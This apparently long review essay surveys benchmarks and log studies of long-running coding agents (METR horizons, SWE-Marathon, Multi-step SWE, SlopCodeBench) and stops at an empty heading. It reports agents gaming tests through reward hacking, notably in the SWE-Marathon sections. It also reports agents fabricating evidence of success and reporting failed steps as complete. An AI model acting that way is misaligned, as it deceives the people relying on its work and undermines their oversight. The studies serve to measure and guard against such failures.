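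ErnestScribbler (2026) tested, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, how much errors in the human times affect the horizons. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task for hours and gave up. Accounting for these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long compared with those of an expert who knows the project, which would make the horizons too long as well. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so the horizon for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

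The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the growth rate. But METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the growth rate wrong as well. The evidence for rapid improvement is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular number of hours.

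### Rebuilding existing programs

METR also paid for MirrorCode and developed it with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent can't see. The original program serves as an oracle, as it did when agents ported Bun. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results in April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

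The best-documented example is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model would be between 6 and 49 times as fast. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate how long a person would take on such a project when nobody has done it under test conditions.

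The full benchmark has 25 programs, including command-line utilities, interpreters and cryptographic tools. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the best score at the benchmark's launch, 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs, even though long running times had become technically possible. The 19-day run in the title cost $2,600.

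Since the programs are open source, models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't explain most of the results, although it may have raised some scores. To limit future contamination, Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) gives agents a compiled program and its documentation and asks them to rebuild the program. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to very large projects such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. Other agents generated the hidden tests by trying many inputs on the original programs. According to daily.dev's summary of the results, none of the nine models in the first trial completely rebuilt any program. The best model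 passed at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 tasks (3%).

GPT-5.5 ranked first on the *ProgramBench* (2026) leaderboard dated 11 May. It had rebuilt one program completely and passed at least 95% of the tests on 27. By autumn, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent in experiments by Lyu, Yin and Zhang passed an average of 79.5% of the hidden tests on 30 of the programs. That average can't be compared with the leaderboard's percentages, because a model could pass 80% of the tests on every program and still complete none.

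A high partial score can also hide a serious fault. A database that passes 95% of its tests might lack only an obscure export format, or it might occasionally return wrong totals. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the software is correct because, according to the leaderboard, tests can't cover all possible inputs.

The gap between 56% on MirrorCode and 0.5% on ProgramBench is weak evidence of how the two leading models compare. The benchmarks used different programs, tests and harnesses, and ProgramBench includes some of the largest programs in common use. Both benchmarks also leave out deciding what the software should do, a large part of ordinary development, because the original program already defines it.

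### How often agents finish their assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers actually wanted done. The company sorted assignments by how long a person would need and estimated how often agents completed them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups:

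| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But even in October, agents given half a day's work or more failed to finish it without help about two times in three.

Fitting a curve like METR's to these figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are rough, because the curve extends far below the shortest tasks in the table, and changing one of the percentages by two points can halve an 80% estimate. Still, the calculation gives no sign of an 80% horizon close to a night's work.

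Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison. Converting general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons gave 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, implying an internal figure of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models inside and outside the company, the ratio fell to 33. Neither ratio is precise, because the benchmark-based horizons are extrapolations.

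Some of the gap has nothing to do with ability. If more than a fifth of real assignments are impossible or too vaguely described, no agent can succeed on 80% of them, however short they are. METR removes such tasks from its set and tells agents exactly what counts as success. It has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Success rates for overnight runs on ordinary company code are therefore likely to be closer to OpenAI's than to METR's.

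Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those to write code for running models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents failed the other 75% of these coding tasks. The figure does not support this, because the 75% would also include any task an agent finished after one correction from a researcher.

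The difference may come from how easy errors are to notice in each job. An agent that monitors a training run can watch for a few known signs, such as a sudden jump in a measurement. Code that serves a model has to be fast and correct under heavy use, and a fault may appear only when many requests arrive at once. OpenAI's percentages don't test this explanation, and the two kinds of task may also differ in length.

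With equal numbers of both tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%, which would hide this difference. A team that knew the separate rates could leave monitoring to agents overnight and save the serving code for the daytime. Answer.AI had found no such pattern with Devin. If one project needed both kinds of work, the chance of agents finishing it unaided would be about 20%, assuming the two parts succeed independently.

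### Better models or better harnesses

METR chooses a harness for each model after tests on a small set of practice tasks, and sometimes uses the developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. This gives each model a fair chance, but the time horizon then describes a model together with its harness, so growth in the horizon can't be credited to the model alone. METR (2026), a progress report from February, mentions separate research on how much the harness matters.

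ProgramBench's leaderboard isolates the model's effect better because every model runs in the same simple harness. The rise from six nearly complete programs for the first trial's best model to 27 for GPT-5.5 is therefore mostly due to the model, including how long it was set to reason. Later Claude versions also got much further with Carlini's C compiler assignment, which suggests that the model mattered there too, but he didn't report whether the harness and budget stayed the same.

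Other experiments show that the prompt and the harness matter too. Lyu, Yin and Zhang raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by adding a single instruction. In Cursor's SQLite experiment, the new harness's worst result after four hours nearly matched the old harness's best. Results varied much less between models in the new harness, so it must have helped some models far more than others. Each combination of model and harness was run only once, but if the pattern holds in more runs, the share of progress due to the harness depends on the model.

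OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% is the hardest to explain. Models and harnesses both changed between March and October, and OpenAI warned that researchers may have given agents different kinds of work. The rates overstate the improvement if researchers chose more tasks that agents were known to handle well, and understate it if they chose more ambitious ones. Researchers also spent more on agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, partly because of a shift to more expensive models. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to give the October assignments to the March models, in both the old and the new harness and with the same budget.

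## SWE-Marathon and studies of run logs: how long runs fail and recover

OpenAI's figures measure how often agents finish a long assignment, but not what goes wrong when they don't. To find that out, researchers have to read logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did and what output it received. In 2026, researchers read the logs of failed runs that lasted roughly overnight. Two other groups studied shorter runs and marked the step where things first went wrong.

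### Twenty projects against the clock

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 20 projects that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents had between two and ten hours and were not told the limit. In eight projects, they had to copy, port or extend existing software, such as Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. In five, they had to clone a commercial web product, such as Slack. Another five involve machine learning, and two are optimisation problems.

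The scoring is strict, so a low score doesn't mean that the agents produced nothing useful. An agent usually has to pass every test, and for some of the web products a second agent must also manage to use the application in a browser. One Slack clone passed the server tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window. Another agent stopped working on a C compiler after passing 778 of 780 visible tests, and the run counted as a failure. Carlini's compiler, which passed 99% of the tests in most suites, would probably have failed by this standard too.

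Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, mostly single agents rather than teams. They ran each combination five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts, and Desai later gave the best rate as 26% in a talk.

In July Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published higher scores when it announced its model K3:

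| Model | Score on SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13% |

Better models explain only part of the rise from 26% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.8 solved less than 30% of tasks in Claude Code when Desai and colleagues tested it earlier, but 40% in the same harness in Kimi's test. Something other than a better model must explain that gain of at least 10 points. Kimi set the models to reason as long as possible, which may have helped. According to Kimi's model card, the test also used tasks recalibrated for a different graphics chip, and Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of tasks. If each score is based on 100 runs, as in the original test, chance could easily explain the order of the top three. The list also predates the GPT-6 models.

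### What ended 526 runs

To find the causes of failure, Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed runs on 10 of the tasks. They set aside 79 with unclear logs and 141 in which the harness or its environment crashed before the agent did anything. Those crashes are not evidence about the models, but they were 19% of the failures, and anyone who left such a run going overnight would have found no work done.

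GPT-5.5 read the logs of the other 526 runs and chose one main cause for each:

| Main cause | Runs | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 219 | 41.6% | The agent submitted code that was wrong or incomplete |
| Timeout | 165 | 31.4% | The agent was still working when time ran out |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4% | The agent tried to satisfy the tests without doing the task |
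| Early stopping | 40 | 7.6% | The agent ended the run with work outstanding |
| Poor self-checking | 21 | 4.0% | The agent's own checks gave it false confidence |

The share of failures from each cause depends on which systems are in the sample. Poor self-checking caused 20% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and reward hacking caused none. Reward hacking caused 57% of the failures of GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, an open-source harness. Desai and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5.5's labels with those of a person or another model.

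Poor self-checking was the main cause in 4.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 also noted weak validation in 524 of the 526 runs, or 99.6%. The figures differ because each run could have only one main cause, while weak validation could be noted whatever the main cause was. For example, an agent might write a compiler that mishandles negative numbers and never test it with one. The main cause would be the faulty code, but the run would also have weak validation because a better test would have exposed the fault.

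Poor self-checking was counted as the main cause of a failure only when misleading checks seemed to have decided the outcome. One agent was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers. Its own tests showed 34,212 passes and no failures, and it submitted the work with full confidence. The official tests were stricter and included cases that its own tests had wrongly accepted.

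The 99.6% is less informative than it looks, because a better test could have caught something in almost any failed run. Desai and colleagues also don't report how many successful runs had equally weak checks. Finding a fault helps only if the agent repairs it, and the agent that stopped with 778 of 780 tests passing had already found the two failures.

### Web products that work for one user at a time

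None of the 526 runs involved a web product. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by having eight models build 12 business applications from an empty folder, with three attempts at each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 74% of the checks on average. This score includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with the solve rates above.

Across all models, the applications passed 79% of the tests for logging in, 50% of those for simultaneous requests and 43% of those for rules about time. The faults were serious ones for a business:

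- In 22 of 24 copies of the online shop system Shopify, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. At least six of the eight models therefore made this mistake in all three attempts.
- In 16 of 24 copies of the appointment service Calendly, two people could book the same slot.
- In 18 of 24 copies of the design program Figma, users could open other people's private workspaces.

An agent that tries out its application as a single user would miss all three. GPT-5.5's copies of the customer database HubSpot had the opposite problem. They passed about 85% of the server tests but only 14% of the browser checks, because users couldn't reach many of the functions.

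Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models handle standard features much better than the logic that makes each product useful. One of their charts exaggerates the difference by comparing each application's best group of tests with its worst, which would show a gap whatever the cause. The averages by type of test are better evidence, and they also support the conclusion.

### Repeated actions

In the 1,300 runs of the main benchmark, models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest was history that the harness resent with every request. Runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

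Some agents also kept repeating the same tool requests. In Terminus 2, 32% of requests exactly repeated an earlier one in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. One agent made the same request 877 times in a row. In three of the five main harnesses, runs with longer streaks of identical requests passed less often. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% in those with the longest.

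Some repeated requests are useful, since an agent should rerun its tests after changing the code. Desai and colleagues classed a smaller share of requests as clear waste, such as rereading a file for no reason or making an edit that changed nothing. This share ranged from 6% to 18%, depending on the harness. Repetition may also result from failure rather than cause it, because an agent that can't solve a problem is more likely to try the same thing again.

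### Why the failures after summaries don't prove that summaries are harmful

None of the 71 scored Terminus 2 runs that relied on compaction summaries passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without them. If every run had an 8.9% chance of passing, 71 failures in a row would happen about 1 time in 750, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

But the two groups of runs were probably different from the start. An agent needs a summary only if its run is long, and runs are often long because the task is hard or the agent is stuck. If agents solved only tasks that they could finish before the context window filled up, every run with a summary would fail even if the summaries were perfect. Three of the seven models used in Terminus 2 had context windows of about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, while the others had about a million. Those three would have needed summaries sooner, and if they were also weaker,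 runs with summaries would have failed more often even if the summaries did no harm.

Task difficulty can reverse such a pattern. *Failure as a Process* cites an analysis of 9,374 runs in which Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the usual link between long runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty. A fair test of summaries would continue copies of the same unfinished run, some with a summary and some with the full history. Lyu, Yin and Zhang used a similar method to compare a cleared context window with an old session.

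### How often agents tried to cheat the tests

Desai and colleagues also checked all 1,300 runs for reward hacking, using a language model to examine the logs and submitted work. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards getting around the tests. In 132 runs (10.2%), it submitted work that relied on doing so, and none of these runs received credit.

The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and together they accounted for 96 of the 132 cases. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7, so an average across models is little help in choosing one for an overnight run.

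The zero is a good result for the benchmark's defences, but a trick that fooled both the tests and the later check would have counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

Before releasing SWE-Marathon's tasks, the researchers had other agents search for ways to cheat, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The final scoring used hidden tests and checked for signs of tampering. Few ordinary projects have such protection. In Anthropic's harness for building applications, for example, only an instruction kept agents from editing the list of tests. Without stronger protection, more attempts to cheat would probably succeed, and the owner would see all the tests passing despite the cheating.

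### Errors that begin early and surface late

*Failure as a Process* examined 1,184 failed runs to find when each one went wrong, which a list of main causes doesn't show. It also examined 610 successful runs. The runs came from seven models in three harnesses, all attempting the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels.

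| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the error that decides the outcome | 7 |
| The agent can no longer recover, judging by what followed | About 12 |
| The first visible sign of the error appears | About 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

In one example, an agent tried at step 2 to move into the project's folder. The command failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add the files to the repository.

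The median gap between the decisive error and the point where the run became unrecoverable was one step, but in a fifth of the runs it was more than ten. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never got back on track, so a better agent or a person might still have saved some of these runs.

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the decisive error was that the agent ignored, misread or failed to check information available to it. The most common specific error, at 30.7%, was an untested assumption, like the one about the folder. Missing knowledge or ability accounted for 32.8% of the failed runs, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest.

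Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. Among the runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference comes from how the annotators counted. In failed runs, but not successful ones, they included only responses made before recovery became impossible, and that point often came before the first signal appeared.

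Agents stopped soon after the point where they could no longer recover in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after that point.

A second model watching the run would have caught only some of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs up to various points, without knowing how the runs ended. Even when it had the task's main requirements, it recognised only 28.8% of the cases in which the run was already lost. In fewer than 9% of failures, it warned before the run was lost.

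### Software agents that recover without noticing their mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and related sets of software repair tasks, and 102 from biological data analysis. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent later acknowledged it.

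After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task 69.5% of the time. That average hides a large difference between the two main kinds of work:

| | Software repair | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed its first mistake | In 24% of cases | Usually |
| Agent completed the task anyway | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
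| Failed runs whose last step looked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback available. Suppose an agent repairs a date function and breaks it for leap years. The agent may never suspect the mistake on its own, but a failing test shows which function is wrong and what it returned, and the same test later confirms the repair. An agent setting up a server may realise that something is wrong but have no test to show where the fault is or whether a repair has worked.

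This fits the results of LH-Bench, where agents repaired nearly all the errors that a compiler or similar tool reported. It also means that the share of errors an agent repairs, r in the earlier formula, depends partly on the project, so a developer can raise it by providing better tests without changing the model.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, though, because the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, including difficulty. Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast as tentative. The 76% figure for mistakes that software agents missed may also be too high, because an agent can fix a failing test without writing that its own earlier step caused the failure. An experiment could measure the effect of feedback directly by giving agents the same tasks with and without tests.

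### Where the two log studies agree and differ

Agents may notice their errors too late to save a run, which would reconcile two studies of Terminal-Bench that appear to conflict. Rahman and colleagues found that agents usually notice their errors, but mostly only after an error message. In *Failure as a Process*, errors stay hidden for a long time, and the first visible sign typically appears after the run is already lost.

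Both put the typical early error on Terminal-Bench at step 7. The two results are hardly independent, because 71% of the runs in *Failure as a Process* come from a published collection that Rahman and colleagues also used. In software repair, the median first mistake came at step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps. The finding that errors begin early therefore applies to command-line tasks, but not necessarily to coding agents in general.

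Studies differ on whether every failed run contains a decisive error. The annotators for *Failure as a Process* marked one in all 1,184 failed runs, while Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of their failures. Their definitions probably explain much of the difference. *Failure as a Process* identifies the decisive error in hindsight, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Only the first definition would include a reasonable guess that later ruined the run.

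The findings on harnesses are easier to reconcile, because a harness can evidently change how often an agent fails without changing the pattern of its failures. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern in all four harnesses they examined and concluded that recovery depends on the task and its feedback. In *Failure as a Process*, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of the tasks in one harness and 40% in another.

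### Finding the mistake the next morning

A developer might ask another model where a failed run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this task. The best model for each type of work identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of the faulty software repairs and 32.3% of the command-line tasks. The models often came close. GPT-5.5's score on software repairs rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct.

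Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model called Scout on their labelled runs and used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by the best agents. On SWE-bench, its choices beat the best single agent's success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Most of Scout's training runs were command-line tasks, so it may be less useful for other work. Still, it chose better than the two much larger models tested in the same role.

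### Old failures in larger projects

Agents from 2023 to 2025 had many of the same problems. AutoGPT repeated finished work, ChatDev approved programs after shallow checks, and Devin spent more than a day on an impossible task. Reward hacking is the clearest new problem, although some of ChatDev's stubs may have had a similar effect. Cemri and colleagues did not list reward hacking separately among the 14 types of failure they identified in 2025.

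We can't tell from the percentages whether a particular problem has become more common. Early stopping made up 6.2% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues labelled and 7.6% in *SWE-Marathon*, but the older study could count several failures in one run and used far smaller tasks. ChatDev's programs averaged 144 lines, while the reference solution for *SWE-Marathon*'s Kubernetes task has about 216,000.

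The two log studies also relied mainly on models from 2025. The models in *Failure as a Process* passed between 19% and 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, depending on the model and harness. By July 2026, Kimi listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on a later version of the benchmark. Newer agents evidently avoid or repair many of the errors that stopped the older ones, but a higher pass rate doesn't show whether their remaining failures also begin early and stay hidden.

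## Multi-step SWE: agents that keep building on their own code

Most benchmarks give an agent one assignment, however long, and grade the result at the end. An agent that develops a product over several days also has to build on its own earlier code, including any mistakes in it. Multi-step SWE, a benchmark from November 2026, tests this with some of the latest models. Zeng and colleagues collected 69 projects and divided them into 574 steps. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, with a limit of two to four hours per step, which allows 10 to 60 hours for a whole project.

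A step is a complete request, such as moving an application to the next version of its framework. The agent starts with the files it left after the previous step and works without help until it stops. A verifier then grades a copy of the files, mostly with tests that the agent has never seen. Most verifiers also repeat tests of earlier behaviour, and the step passes only if every check succeeds. The next step begins even if the last one failed, so an agent can still repair old faults.

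### One interpreter through five versions of Lua

In one project, the agent uses Java to write a Lua interpreter, a program that runs code written in the programming language Lua. The agent gets the Lua 5.1 manual, the official tests for that version and some sample programs. It has no internet access, so it can't download an existing interpreter. In the next four steps, it has to update its interpreter to Lua 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and finally 5.5.

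Some versions change existing behaviour as well as adding features. Lua 5.3 introduced whole numbers as a separate type, so 10/2 prints as 5 in Lua 5.2 and as 5.0 in Lua 5.3. If an agent's interpreter stores all numbers the same way, which was a good choice in the first step, the agent has to change the code in the third step wherever the interpreter calculates or prints a number.

The verifier rebuilds the interpreter from its source code, runs the official tests and compares the interpreter's output with recorded output from the standard Lua interpreter. Some test programs are supposed to stop with an error. Without them, an interpreter that never reported errors could pass.

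Zeng and colleagues don't give step-by-step results for Lua, but they do for a similar project, in which agents update a tool for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through 14 versions of the network's rules. Of 36 attempts by the nine models, 15 passed the first step and three passed all 14, taking between 6.4 and 7.5 hours each. Only three attempts passed the thirteenth step but six passed the fourteenth, so at least three recovered after failing the thirteenth.

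### Many passed steps, few finished projects

Each model attempted every project four times.

| Model | Steps passed | Attempts that completed the project | Projects completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
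| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Of the 69 projects, 38 were never completed by any model. The top two models completed 51 and 49 of their 276 attempts. That difference is too small to rank them, and the models also ran in different harnesses.

Completion rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 15.0% of attempts at making an existing library faster and 13.9% of attempts at moving an old application to newer software. The rate was 5.1% for adding features release by release, and only 2.9% for projects that follow a standard or tool through successive versions, such as the Lua interpreter.

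A step can fail even when the software works, and the scores don't show how close an agent came to passing. In 88% of the cases where agents failed to speed up a library, the output was correct but the code wasn't faster than the reference solution. In the Ethereum project, the verifier ran between about 1,000 and 3,800 cases per step, and one wrong answer was enough to fail the step.

### Why failures come in runs

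Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. A failed step must sometimes cause later failures, because the verifiers repeat old tests and a single unrepaired fault can fail several steps in a row. But differences in difficulty between projects could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of passing each step in 40% of projects and a 3% chance in the others, and no step affects any other. The agent would pass 71% of steps after a success and 14% after a failure, almost exactly the measured rates, because a passed step is usually a sign of an easy project. Combining nine models has a similar effect, because a passed step is also a sign of a strong model.

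Other results suggest that difficulty matters a lot. Agents failed 59% of the steps in the first fifth of a project, when they had written little code that could cause trouble later, compared with 72% in the last fifth. Models also tended to fail the same projects repeatedly, even though each attempt started from scratch. Neither result is conclusive, because a model could make the same damaging mistake in all four attempts, and steps vary in size. The first step is often the largest. For a PHP interpreter, the reference solution for that step has about 37,000 lines.

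Agents would have to attempt each step twice, once on their own code and once on correct code, to show how much they fail because of mistakes in their earlier code and how much because the step itself is hard. Zeng and colleagues plan to add this comparison.

### The same work on correct code

Two earlier benchmarks include such a comparison. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 tasks from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when they started each task from the correct code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The tasks were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

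These scores combine how much of the new behaviour works with how much old behaviour the agent has broken. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate while regressions accumulated. One broken function can lower the score of every later piece of work until the agent repairs it. The drop from 80% to 38% therefore exaggerates how much worse the agents became at writing new code, though the software's owner would still have to deal with the regressions.

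The results in *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of single rounds when it started from correct code, but scored only 44.0% when it had to continue from its own. However, the second test ends each attempt at the first failure and counts all later rounds as failed. In a nine-round task, about the average length, an agent with a 78.9% chance of passing each round would score only 37% on one attempt under this rule, even if its own code never caused any trouble. The benchmark counts a round as passed if any of four attempts passes it, which would raise the score to 74% if the attempts failed independently. The measured 44.0% is between these figures, so problems in the agent's earlier code may have lowered its score a lot or very little.

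*SWE-Milestone* is therefore the better evidence that agents' own earlier mistakes hurt their later work. Both benchmarks tested models from the first half of 2026, so it is unknown how large the effect is for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Stopping early and reporting success

Few agents in Multi-step SWE failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used about a quarter to a third of the available time, leaving well over an hour unused. To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label the agents' closing messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, without showing it the outcomes.

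| Closing message | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reports the step as complete and names no fault | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Gives the time limit as the reason for stopping | 3% |

Agents' reports of success were barely informative. When agents reported a step as complete and named no fault, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more reliable. Of the steps it reported this way, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall. It also named a problem in 68% of its failed steps, more than any other model.

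The agents that named a problem and stopped anyway had a median of 66 minutes left. A harness could send them back to work, as some harnesses already do when a test fails. This wouldn't help the 52% whose messages contained nothing for the harness to act on. A longer time limit might not help either, because when the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long.

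### What agents compared their work with

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but their own tests could contain the same misreading of the specification as their code. While building an email server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in a command for moving messages because a test it had written required that order. The official standard, which gives the correct order, was in the project folder.

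Other agents saw evidence of a fault but found a reason to dismiss it. While DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was working on PDAL, a library for processing three-dimensional scans, its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specifies 0. The agent accepted this because the previous release's code did the same. It stopped with more than three hours left, and the step failed.

Checking against an independent reference can expose such mistakes. In a project to modernise an old Java application, GPT-6 Astra upgraded the Guice library from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade but then compared the application's behaviour with the original's. It noticed the difference, went back to the old version of Guice and passed the step.

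Zeng and colleagues report that agents in passing runs differed from those in failing runs mainly in what they compared their work with. They support this with selected examples but don't count how often an oracle determined whether a run passed. Still, the explanation fits the results of LH-Bench and the log studies.

### How code decays as agents extend it

Code can pass every test and still be hard to change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. They first published it in March and later expanded it to 36 problems with 196 steps in total, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, then adds other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. The agent starts each checkpoint with its own code but no memory of the earlier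 conversation.

The main measure of decay, called erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that is in overly complex functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here means the number of separate paths through a function, roughly one more than its number of decisions. Erosion is the share of the total weight of all functions that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten small functions with a weight of 20 each. The program's erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature by putting 5 more decisions and 44 more lines into the large function, that function's weight rises to 300 and erosion rises to 60%.

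Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a resource manager's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 as its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven options, each with two nearly identical blocks of code. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly long-winded, rose in 75.5% of runs.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 68% in the agents' code and 34% in the open-source projects, and average verbosity was 44% and 19%, respectively. They calculate that erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as between sampled commits in the open-source projects. The comparison of growth rates is weaker because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a mature one.

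None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed the tests for new behaviour at 28.1% of checkpoints, but only 14.8% when tests from earlier checkpoints also had to pass. So at almost half of the checkpoints where its new work was right, something older was broken. Scores were low partly because agents had to guess some unusual cases from the description. Newer models have hardly improved on the stricter measure. In November, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page with 16.3%, only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5.

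Erosion doesn't seem to explain these failures. It had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17), which code length predicted much better. Instructions to avoid bloated code cut erosion by 34% to 58% in three GPT models, but the share of checkpoints passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and in most cases the code still got worse with each extension. Messy code may matter more in projects with far more than eight extensions, or when a person has to take over, but the benchmark didn't test either.

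### StateHarness: keeping a record of the project

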